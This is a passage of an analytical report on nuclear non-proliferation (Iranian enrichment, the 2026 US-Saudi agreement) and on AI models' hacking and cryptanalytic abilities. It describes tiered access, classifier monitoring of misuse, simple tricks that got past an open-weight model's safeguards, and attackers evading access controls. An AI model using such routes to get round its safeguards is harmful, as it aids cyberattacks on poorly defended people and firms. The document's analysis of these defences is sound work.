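| 5 per cent | First limit in the 2026 Saudi agreement | 78 per cent |
| 20 per cent | Possible later limit in the Saudi agreement | 92 per cent |
| 60 per cent | Iran's stock in 2025 | 98 per cent |

The IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's rule of thumb, about 42 kg is enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had enough for ten. No power reactor runs on uranium enriched to that level. Iran gave two explanations for the enrichment, medical isotopes and a response to sabotage and sanctions, and the second is easier to believe.

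Still, having such a stock did not mean that Iran had decided to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies said in the spring of 2025 that it was not building one. Iran had latency, and it seems to have hoped that being so close to a bomb would deter an attack or get it a better agreement.

### What the June 2025 strikes hit

Iran's latency did not deter Israel from attacking on 13 June 2025 or the United States from joining on 22 June. Between them they bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and the complex at Isfahan where Iran turned uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Israel also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. It bombed an unfinished 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor at Arak that was the same size and general kind as CIRUS.

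Neither country attacked Bushehr or the research reactor in Tehran that the United States had supplied. An Israeli military spokesman said on 19 June that Israel had hit Bushehr, but the military withdrew the statement within hours, calling it a mistake.

The choice of targets closely matches the engineers' distinctions. The attackers struck enrichment sites and the reactor best suited to making plutonium for weapons, but left the light-water power station alone. This is better evidence than officials' speeches, because both governments badly wanted to stop an Iranian bomb and would have had little reason to spare a plant they thought essential to it.

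But Israel and the United States had other reasons to spare the Bushehr reactor. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned the UN Security Council that a direct hit could release a great deal of radioactivity, and the Gulf states take their drinking water from the sea beside it. Hundreds of Russians also worked there. Countries have been readier to bomb reactors with no fuel in them. Iraq attacked Bushehr while it was under construction, Israel destroyed an Iraqi research reactor in 1981 before it started up, and the Arak reactor was also unfinished when it was bombed. So the strikes show that Israel and the United States feared enrichment more than Bushehr, but not that they considered Bushehr safe.

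### What inspectors lost

Before the strikes, inspectors regularly measured Iran's declared uranium, so the world knew the stock's size almost to the kilogram. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Inspectors returned in August to watch operators replace fuel at Bushehr, but they did not return to the bombed enrichment plants. In June 2026 they still could not inspect the sites affected by the war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the IAEA, in its report of 1 September 2026, could not establish the stock's size, composition or location. Grossi told the agency's board that the lack of information was a "serious proliferation concern", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

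The United States was again at war with Iran by March 2026, and in June the two governments reached a preliminary agreement. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that American officials read journalists a draft under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Dilution means mixing the uranium with less enriched material. Iran could enrich it again, but repeating the work would take time, which is the kind of delay the 1946 consultants hoped denaturing would provide. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief has insisted the uranium will stay in the country.

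After the agreement, the US Senate rejected a resolution to halt the war on 24 September. On 9 November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described renewed talks, but there was still no final nuclear agreement by the end of the month.

Bombing clearly destroyed many centrifuges but, as far as anyone outside Iran can tell, did much less damage to the country's stock of enriched uranium. Nearly all the work needed to enrich that stock to weapons grade has already been done. Iran could finish it with a small number of advanced centrifuges in an ordinary building. Before June 2025, outsiders could see the danger and argued about how to respond. Iran's known plants are now less of a threat, but outsiders know much less about what else Iran has.

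### The Emirati promise

The United States sells reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have signed a "123 agreement", named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Arms Control Association lists nine conditions that the law now sets for these agreements. Among other things, the buyer must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, use nothing it receives for weapons, and get American consent before it enriches or reprocesses American material. The president can waive a condition, but then both houses of Congress must approve the agreement. An agreement that meets every condition takes effect after Congress has had 90 days of continuous session to review it, unless Congress passes a resolution against it.

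The 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates went beyond these conditions. The Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, even with their own equipment. American officials began calling this promise the "gold standard", and many people now use the phrase to also include acceptance of the IAEA's stricter inspection rules. The Emirates then bought four large reactors from South Korea, which run on imported fuel and now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

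Of the twenty-six American 123 agreements in force, only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the gold standard (Menton, 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). The Emirati promise is also conditional, since the Emirates may ask to revise their terms if the United States gives another country in the region better ones.

### The Saudi agreement

American and Saudi officials discussed nuclear cooperation for more than a decade, but the talks kept stalling because Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment or accept the stricter inspections. The Biden administration considered some form of Saudi enrichment as part of a deal in which the kingdom would recognise Israel, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Marco Rubio, who as a senator had co-written a bill to require Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment and accept the inspections, later helped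 as secretary of state to send Congress an agreement that contains neither commitment.

President Trump announced the agreement with Saudi Arabia on 22 July 2026. It runs for 30 years. According to a summary by FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, it permits the transfer of reactors, equipment and low-enriched fuel. Saudi Arabia may not reprocess used fuel without American approval.

The dispute is mainly about enrichment. Once the agreement takes effect, the two governments will spend two years on a joint study of whether to enrich uranium in the United States and Saudi Arabia. If they then agree in writing, a plant in Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 per cent and, after another study, to 20 per cent, a level that some new reactor designs need. Press reports describe a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudis access to the centrifuges. The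 Wall Street Journal reported that if the study recommends against such a plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich on its own or with another supplier after ten years. The details may be in two side letters that remain secret.

Officials' statements about the agreement are hard to reconcile. Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material". Chris Wright, the energy secretary, told reporters it was "just not true" that the agreement granted enrichment and reprocessing, according to Exchange Monitor. Wright is strictly correct, since Menton finds nothing in the public text that obliges the United States to supply the technology. But the text "establishes a potential future pathway to cooperation on uranium enrichment". The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

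Saudi Arabia has no working reactor, and Wright himself saw no near-term reason to enrich there. A survey by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called some of its uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". He added that Saudi Arabia did not want one, and he may have made the threat to get Americans to work harder against Iran. Still, few governments seeking enrichment technology have said publicly when they would use it to build a bomb.

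### The Additional Protocol and its substitute

In 1997 the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each country can choose to sign, because Iraq's secret enrichment work had shown how much inspectors could miss when they checked only declared material. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places that contain no nuclear material or that the country never declared. About 144 countries have ratified one. Iran applied the protocol under the 2015 nuclear agreement and stopped in 2021.

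Saudi Arabia has not signed one, and the 2026 agreement does not require it to. Instead, Saudi Arabia and the United States negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Inspectors could visit such a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. The comparison below relies mainly on the Arms Control Association's review of the text.

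| What inspectors want to see | Ordinary safeguards | Bilateral agreement | Additional Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared nuclear material | Yes | Yes, with short-notice visits to covered sites | Yes, with short-notice visits to the whole site |
| Centrifuge workshops without uranium | No | Only as part of work with the United States | Yes |
| Uranium mines and mills | No | Apparently not, if Saudi Arabia works alone | Yes |
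| Undeclared sites | Only by a rarely used special inspection | No clear right; the governments must consult | Yes |

Grossi's description of the bilateral measures as "added layers of very stringent verification" seems fair for the sites they cover, but a country planning a secret plant would not put it at a site it shares with Americans. Iran tested its first centrifuges in a Tehran workshop. If Saudi engineers built centrifuges in a similar workshop without bringing in uranium, neither ordinary safeguards nor the bilateral measures would clearly entitle an inspector to look inside.

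Wright defended the omission by saying that only two American nuclear partners had accepted the Additional Protocol. Menton points out that in fact all but two have accepted it. The exceptions, Argentina and Brazil, inspect each other through a regional agency that works with the IAEA. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with American support, made an Additional Protocol or a similar regional arrangement a condition for selling enrichment technology. Its guidelines are not binding, but the United States had spent years asking other sellers to follow them.

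### The argument about influence

The administration's case is mostly about who will build the reactors. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises jobs and exports from a multibillion-dollar partnership and says the two agreements uphold the highest standards of non-proliferation. Supporters outside government make a better argument. The Daily Signal's *US-Saudi 123 Agreement Is Good for Energy Security, Nonproliferation, and Nuclear Safety* argues that whoever builds the first Saudi power stations will shape the rules and habits of the whole programme, and that Russia or China would do this less well.

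Miller, who opposes lax rules, has similarly argued that the United States loses influence by insisting on the gold standard. A customer that dislikes American terms can buy elsewhere, which leaves Washington with no supplies to cut off. Events since 2009 partly support his argument. According to War on the Rocks, other countries mostly refused the Emirati terms while Russia and China won contracts, though generous financing also helped them. Before the agreement, Saudi Arabia had asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but no American ones, to bid on its first two reactors.

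Miller's argument is a good reason not to demand a permanent promise from every buyer, but it is a poor defence of this agreement, which goes well beyond dropping that demand. If influence comes from a customer's dependence on foreign fuel, the United States loses that influence by helping the customer make its own. The argument also gives no reason for the United States to stop requiring the Additional Protocol, which nearly all its other partners accept.

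The threat that Saudi Arabia will buy from another country is also more convincing for reactors than for centrifuges. Menton finds that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to customers. Russia's state company prefers to sell fuel for the life of the reactor. The Arms Control Association adds that the commercial gain is also uncertain. In the 2000s the Bush administration promised the same gain from nuclear trade with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since.

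### What the critics want

In *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the Arms Control Association asks senators to block the agreement but allows that nuclear cooperation can be an important tool against the spread of weapons. It is demanding oversight, since it objects to enrichment and weak inspection, and it would presumably accept American reactors in Saudi Arabia on the terms the United Arab Emirates agreed to.

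Other critics focus on the black box. An article in the Washington Examiner (2026) warned that Saudi Arabia could nationalise the plant, as it did the American-owned oil company Aramco, or that Saudi staff could learn enough to build a secret one, as Khan did. Keeping Saudis out of the building would make it less likely that they learn how to build another. It would not stop the government from seizing the plant by force, although the plant would be difficult to run once its designers had left.

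Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, told reporters that the Saudi nuclear agreement was "about megatons and not megawatts", since a country with so much oil, gas, wind and sun does not need nuclear electricity (Zengerle 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). Americans used to say the same of Iran. The argument is weak, because the United Arab Emirates also has plenty of oil and sunshine, and it built four reactors without seeking a bomb. An oil exporter may want to sell its oil and gas abroad instead of burning them at home. Saudi Arabia's request for enrichment is more suspicious than its request for reactors.

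Markey and Jeff Merkley, another Democratic senator, introduced a resolution against the agreement on 15 October. On 1 December they expected a Senate vote late that week or early the next, and Zengerle thought the resolution unlikely to pass. Even if both houses passed it, Trump could veto it. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement was not yet in force on 3 December but was expected to take effect later that month. The Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so the next Congress could still obstruct the agreement. Trump has also said that it depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but its text contains no such condition.

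### When a country refuses the line

Restricting enrichment is technically compatible with civilian nuclear power. Bushehr and the Emirati reactors show that a country can have nuclear electricity without making its own fuel, and buying fuel is usually cheaper. The gold standard also bars reprocessing, so the plutonium stays in the used fuel. Suspicion is therefore justified mainly for national enrichment plants, especially those with no reactors to supply.

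Some suspicion of nuclear power is justified, because its uranium has to be enriched and the centrifuge designs that reached Pakistan and Iran came from a company that supplied European power stations. The 1946 consultants wanted enrichment plants to be under international ownership. Without that, restricting enrichment means allowing some countries to do it and not others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no such rule, so governments that resent the restriction can present their refusal to accept it as a defence of equal rights.

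One compromise is for a country to invest in an enrichment plant abroad. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* suggests that Saudi Arabia could do this in the United States, which would keep the centrifuges out of the kingdom and give it a claim on the fuel. The Shah's investment in Eurodif was roughly the same arrangement. It kept the technology in France, as intended, but Iran got no fuel after the revolution and remembers the episode as proof that such arrangements cannot be trusted. A Saudi version would need a guarantee that fuel would still be delivered during a dispute, which is when the United States would want to withhold it.

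When Iran refused to give up enrichment, other governments tried sanctions, sabotage, negotiated limits and war. The limits agreed in 2015 have the best record. They let Iran continue enriching uranium, but only to a low level and with a small stock, and inspectors could check both. Iran kept to them for about three years. Critics of the agreement were right that its main limits would expire, and nobody knows what Iran would have done then.

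The United States has chosen to make an exception for Saudi Arabia, and other countries have noticed such exceptions before. Washington dropped its opposition to South Korean enrichment in November 2025 and is now negotiating how much to allow. Iran is less likely to accept the 15 to 20 years without enrichment that Trump has suggested if Saudi Arabia may have an enrichment plant much sooner. The United Arab Emirates, which already has reactors while Saudi Arabia is only planning them, could use the revision clause in its own agreement to ask for the right to enrich.

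## Hacking ability in general-purpose AI models

A country can have nuclear electricity without owning a centrifuge, but it is less clear that a company can build a model that is excellent at programming and poor at breaking into computers. The best case to examine is Claude Mythos, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic announced the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and said it would not offer the model to the public, largely because the model was so good at hacking.

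### What the first model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner never intended, and an exploit is a means of using that flaw. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times.

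A company's announcement is also an advertisement, so scores on standard tests are more useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos Preview, gives several. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, the model solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran, in each of ten tries. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software from a description. Mythos Preview did this in 83 per cent of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best previous model.

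The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never completed them all.

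The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. In those first tests, Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The version Anthropic gave to its partners completed that simulation in 3 of 10 later attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress.

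### Finding a flaw to repair it, and finding it to use it

Suppose a program fails to check whether the person who asks for a file is allowed to see it. To repair it, an engineer has to read the code, work out what the programmer assumed, find where the assumption fails and confirm that the failure is real. An attacker has to take the same steps in the same order, but then writes an exploit instead of a correction.

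Defenders have uses for exploits too. A large program may have thousands of suspected flaws, most of them harmless, and a working exploit proves that a particular flaw is dangerous. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it could check its own findings by writing exploits. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which tested the model, reported that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. This helped them decide which minor flaws to repair.

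Security fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix reveals that there was a flaw. Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). The researchers gave the model fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users of the browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

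A request to look for flaws in a program reads the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. Uranium enrichment has a similar problem, since enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. But an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

The two tasks share most of their steps, but the last step, turning a vulnerability into an exploit, can be much harder than the rest. Opus 4.6 helped find several vulnerabilities in Firefox but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced exploits reliably in a later version of the test, though Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's defences. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability worried the company most.

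Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by combining about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that moves data across the internet, received one report of a minor vulnerability and four false alarms from it. Earlier AI tools had apparently already found most of curl's flaws. Anthropic's partners found far more flaws in their own software, but they also had up to $100 million of free use of the model to search for them.

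### Whether Anthropic trained it to hack

Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means that the model can work through a long task by itself. The model's other scores support this explanation. *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026) reports that it scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing faults in real software, compared with 80.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. On the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, it scored 97.6 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Practice at hacking would hardly explain the improvement in mathematics.

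Outsiders still cannot check Anthropic's account of how much practice the model had at hacking, because the company has not published the tasks it trained on. Ordinary programming also includes a good deal of security work. A model that learns to repair software faults will encounter many that an attacker could use.

In an August 2026 announcement, Z.ai similarly described GLM-5.3's hacking skills as "emergent", meaning that they appeared without being the aim. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as its predecessor and that "every gain comes from post-training". A developer first trains a base model to predict huge amounts of text and code, then in post-training gives it tasks to practise and rewards good results.

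This supports the idea that hacking ability comes with programming ability, but not conclusively. If all the improvement came from practice, the choice of practice tasks may have mattered. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as adjusting their open-weight models specifically to do better at cyber tasks. Z.ai could presumably have left out any security exercises it used, and nobody outside the company knows how much worse the model would then have been at hacking.

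### Hacking scores and general scores

The experience of two companies is limited evidence, so researchers have compared scores across many models. If the models that do best at mathematics, programming and general knowledge also do best at hacking, one underlying ability may account for most of their skill at hacking.

The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, behind all their marks. Krakauer (2026) applies the idea to AI in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and points out that "general intelligence" in this sense means that abilities are correlated, not merely that somebody has a lot of them.

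To look for such a factor, a researcher makes a grid with a row for each model and a column for each test. A computer then gives each model a score, a weighted sum of all its test results, with the weights chosen so that the scores account for as much of the variation in the grid as possible. It then computes a second set of scores that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the tests were unrelated, the first set would account for little more of the variation than the later ones. This method is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar but also allows each test to measure something of its own.

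Richard Ren and colleagues used this method in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They calculated a general ability score for each model in a large group and compared it with the model's results on tests that researchers had presented as measures of safety. Many of these results rose with general ability, so a company could pass off ordinary progress as progress in safety. More capable models also correctly answered more questions on topics relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Those models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions about hacking is very different from breaking into a network.

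Later work has found much the same pattern in benchmark scores generally. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component, general capability, and a second that barely stood out from what random numbers would produce. Epoch AI named the second component "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. A model that scored high on it was good at long tasks with tools but weak at vision and perhaps mathematics.

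Epoch AI separately measured how closely tests agree when ranking models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for two tests of the same kind and 0.68 for two tests of different kinds. Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so a model's rank on one test typically accounts for a little less than half of the variation in its rank on a different kind of test. The relationship is strong, but models can still differ considerably in their particular strengths.

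Hacking seems to fit the pattern. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on both Epoch AI's index of general ability and its cyber index. Mythos Preview was above both Anthropic's own trend for general ability and Epoch AI's trend for hacking. General models have since found weaknesses in cryptography.

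### What a high correlation proves

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older and have had more schooling, but the connection mostly disappears among children of the same age. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. It is more useful to compare models released at about the same time, because the differences are easier to see.

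According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8 per cent of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting a known flaw, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. In a six-hour test on a third set of tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247. The near-tie on CyberGym may mean little, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest score that test allows. The other two results suggest that models that perform similarly on many tasks can still differ a great deal in their ability to write exploits.

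Because programming and hacking ability are highly correlated, a company that makes its next model much better at programming should expect it to be better at hacking too, and should test it before release. But the correlation comes from models whose makers were mostly trying to improve everything at once, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if a company tried to improve one skill and hold back the other. Athletes with strong arms usually have strong legs, but someone who trains only their legs will not develop their arms to the same degree.

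To test whether hacking ability can be removed on its own, a developer could train two models in the same way, leave security material and exercises out of one, and measure what else that model lost. Researchers have tried something like this for biology by filtering training data. Hacking ability looks harder to remove than biology knowledge, because finding flaws depends mainly on understanding code, which is what programmers pay for. The ability to write exploits is probably easier to remove on its own, since models differ so much at it, but defenders would then lose a useful way to check which flaws are real.

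### Restricting the users instead of the model

Anthropic left the hacking ability in Mythos Preview and restricted who could use it. This approach is called tiered access, in which a company gives a model's riskier abilities only to users it has vetted. The launch partners in April 2026 were eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than forty others that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for defensive security work.

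Anthropic monitored its vetted partners' requests with automatic classifiers that sorted possible misuse into three classes. The first, which includes building a computer worm, almost never has an innocent purpose. The second, developing exploits, has some innocent uses but could do great harm. The third, looking for vulnerabilities, is usually innocent, and it remained the hardest to restrict because so many honest people do it. Anthropic blocked nothing for these partners, but it planned to block the first class and most of the second in models for general release.

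Access widened quickly. By early June the programme had about 200 partners in more than fifteen countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. On 9 June Anthropic released the same new model to approved defenders as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, and to the public as Fable 5. When a Fable 5 user asks for something the safeguards forbid, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is slightly misleading, because Fable 5 has the capabilities and Anthropic only blocks their use. In October the company replaced its single programme for vetted partners with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

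This arrangement lets a company keep the useful ability and see some misuse as it happens, because every request passes through its computers. It depends on honest applicants and on filters that can recognise a dangerous request. Anthropic reported in June that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The main weakness of the arrangement is that it covers only one company's models.

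### How long a restriction lasts

Z.ai also began with tiered access. In August 2026, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in what Axios calls controlled environments. By mid-September, anyone could download it, so Z.ai can no longer see what people ask it to do or withdraw it from those who misuse it.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got around the downloaded model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in this result. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it, so even perfect safeguards would have been only a temporary obstacle.

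The value of tiered access therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. He and a colleague at Epoch AI looked for the date when the best closed models had scored about as well as GLM-5.3 on the cyber index. Mantell and Stewart give the scores and warn that some rest on only a few tests.

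| Model | Appeared in 2026 | Cyber index | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 160 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October | 171 | No |

Other estimates are similar or shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked at two slightly older open models and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag in general ability is smaller. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and Raschka (2026) put it at 93 days on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The longer lag in hacking is another sign that hacking ability does not improve exactly in step with general ability.

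Six or seven months is a long time in this field. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take a person, had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate applied to both open and closed models, a lag of 6.5 months would mean that the best closed model could handle tasks about 2.6 times (2^(6.5/4.7)) as long as the best open one could. But the open model would soon catch up with any particular ability, so tiered access can give defenders a head start of about half a year but cannot keep a dangerous ability from attackers permanently.

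Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thought the head start was already over in June. Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which he took to mean that governments could no longer limit these abilities to well-meaning users. That was a little early, since GLM-5.3 still scored below Mythos Preview when it came out two months later, but an attacker does not need the best model to break into a badly protected network.

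### Attack and defence in 2026

Defenders made good use of the time they had. Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners found in important software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its model had found in 269 open-source projects.

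Formal verification can rule out particular kinds of flaw, which finding flaws one at a time never does. It gives a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program cannot misbehave in a specified way. It used to be so slow that specialists needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing flaws. Some of the proofs cover only inputs up to a set size, and a program can meet its specification and still have a flaw that nobody thought to rule out. But attackers cannot invalidate a proof by using a better model.

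The year's most alarming episode also began with defenders. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency repairs for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites for fear of attack. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into decoy computers that a researcher had left unprotected, but nobody had reported mass attacks. Researchers using general-purpose models had found the flaws before any criminal is known to have used them, but the discovery also created a dangerous few days in which site owners had to install the repair.

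On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed models, the two obvious ways around tiered access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them.

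Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month without any obvious disaster. After the PHP flaws and a run of other serious disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry would have to change how it works.

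GLM-5.3's quiet first month does little to support his original argument. Defenders had already spent five months repairing flaws with a stronger model when it arrived, so that month is poor evidence about what would have happened in April. But the rise in attacks that the British agency described was serious but manageable, which counts against the predictions of disaster. The available figures don't allow a direct comparison of attackers and defenders, since defenders count the flaws they find and governments count the attacks they hear about.

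The benefits and the dangers also fall on different people. A large company with a security team can search its own code with the newest model and install repairs within hours. After someone else repairs a flaw, a hospital or small firm that runs old software remains vulnerable until it installs the update, and in the meantime the published repair makes the flaw easier to exploit.

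## Mathematical ability and the cryptography findings of 2026

Nobody can repair a flaw in the mathematics behind an encryption method the way programmers can usually repair a flaw in a program, and everyone who relies on the method has to switch to another. General-purpose AI models found flaws of this kind during 2026, so it matters whether a company could build a model that is good at mathematics but bad at breaking codes.

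Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On the internet it mostly relies on calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo, which *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, by the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), calls mathematical puzzles. RSA, a common method, uses multiplication. Suppose a bank publishes the numbers 55 and 3. A customer who wants to send the number 7 raises it to the power 3, divides the result (343) by 55, and sends the remainder, 13. The bank raises 13 to the power 27, divides by 55, and gets back a remainder of 7. It chose its secret number, 27, so that 3 × 27 is one more than a multiple of (5 − 1) × (11 − 1), which it could do because it knew that 55 is 5 × 11. Anyone who can factor 55 can work out the same number. Real keys use numbers of about 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to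 factor those.

Nobody has proved that there is no fast way to factor large numbers. People trust RSA because mathematicians have looked for one for decades and failed. Pimpale (2026) warned in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that AI might break assumptions as shaky as this one. A fast factoring method would be a discovery in number theory, and whoever found it could read other people's RSA-encrypted messages with little further work.

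The first results came in July. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

### The lattice papers

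On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results about lattices found by an unreleased Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and those used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Finding the lattice point nearest to a given position is very hard without a secret description of the grid. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, but nobody knew how one could solve lattice problems quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore based its main "post-quantum" standards on these problems: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

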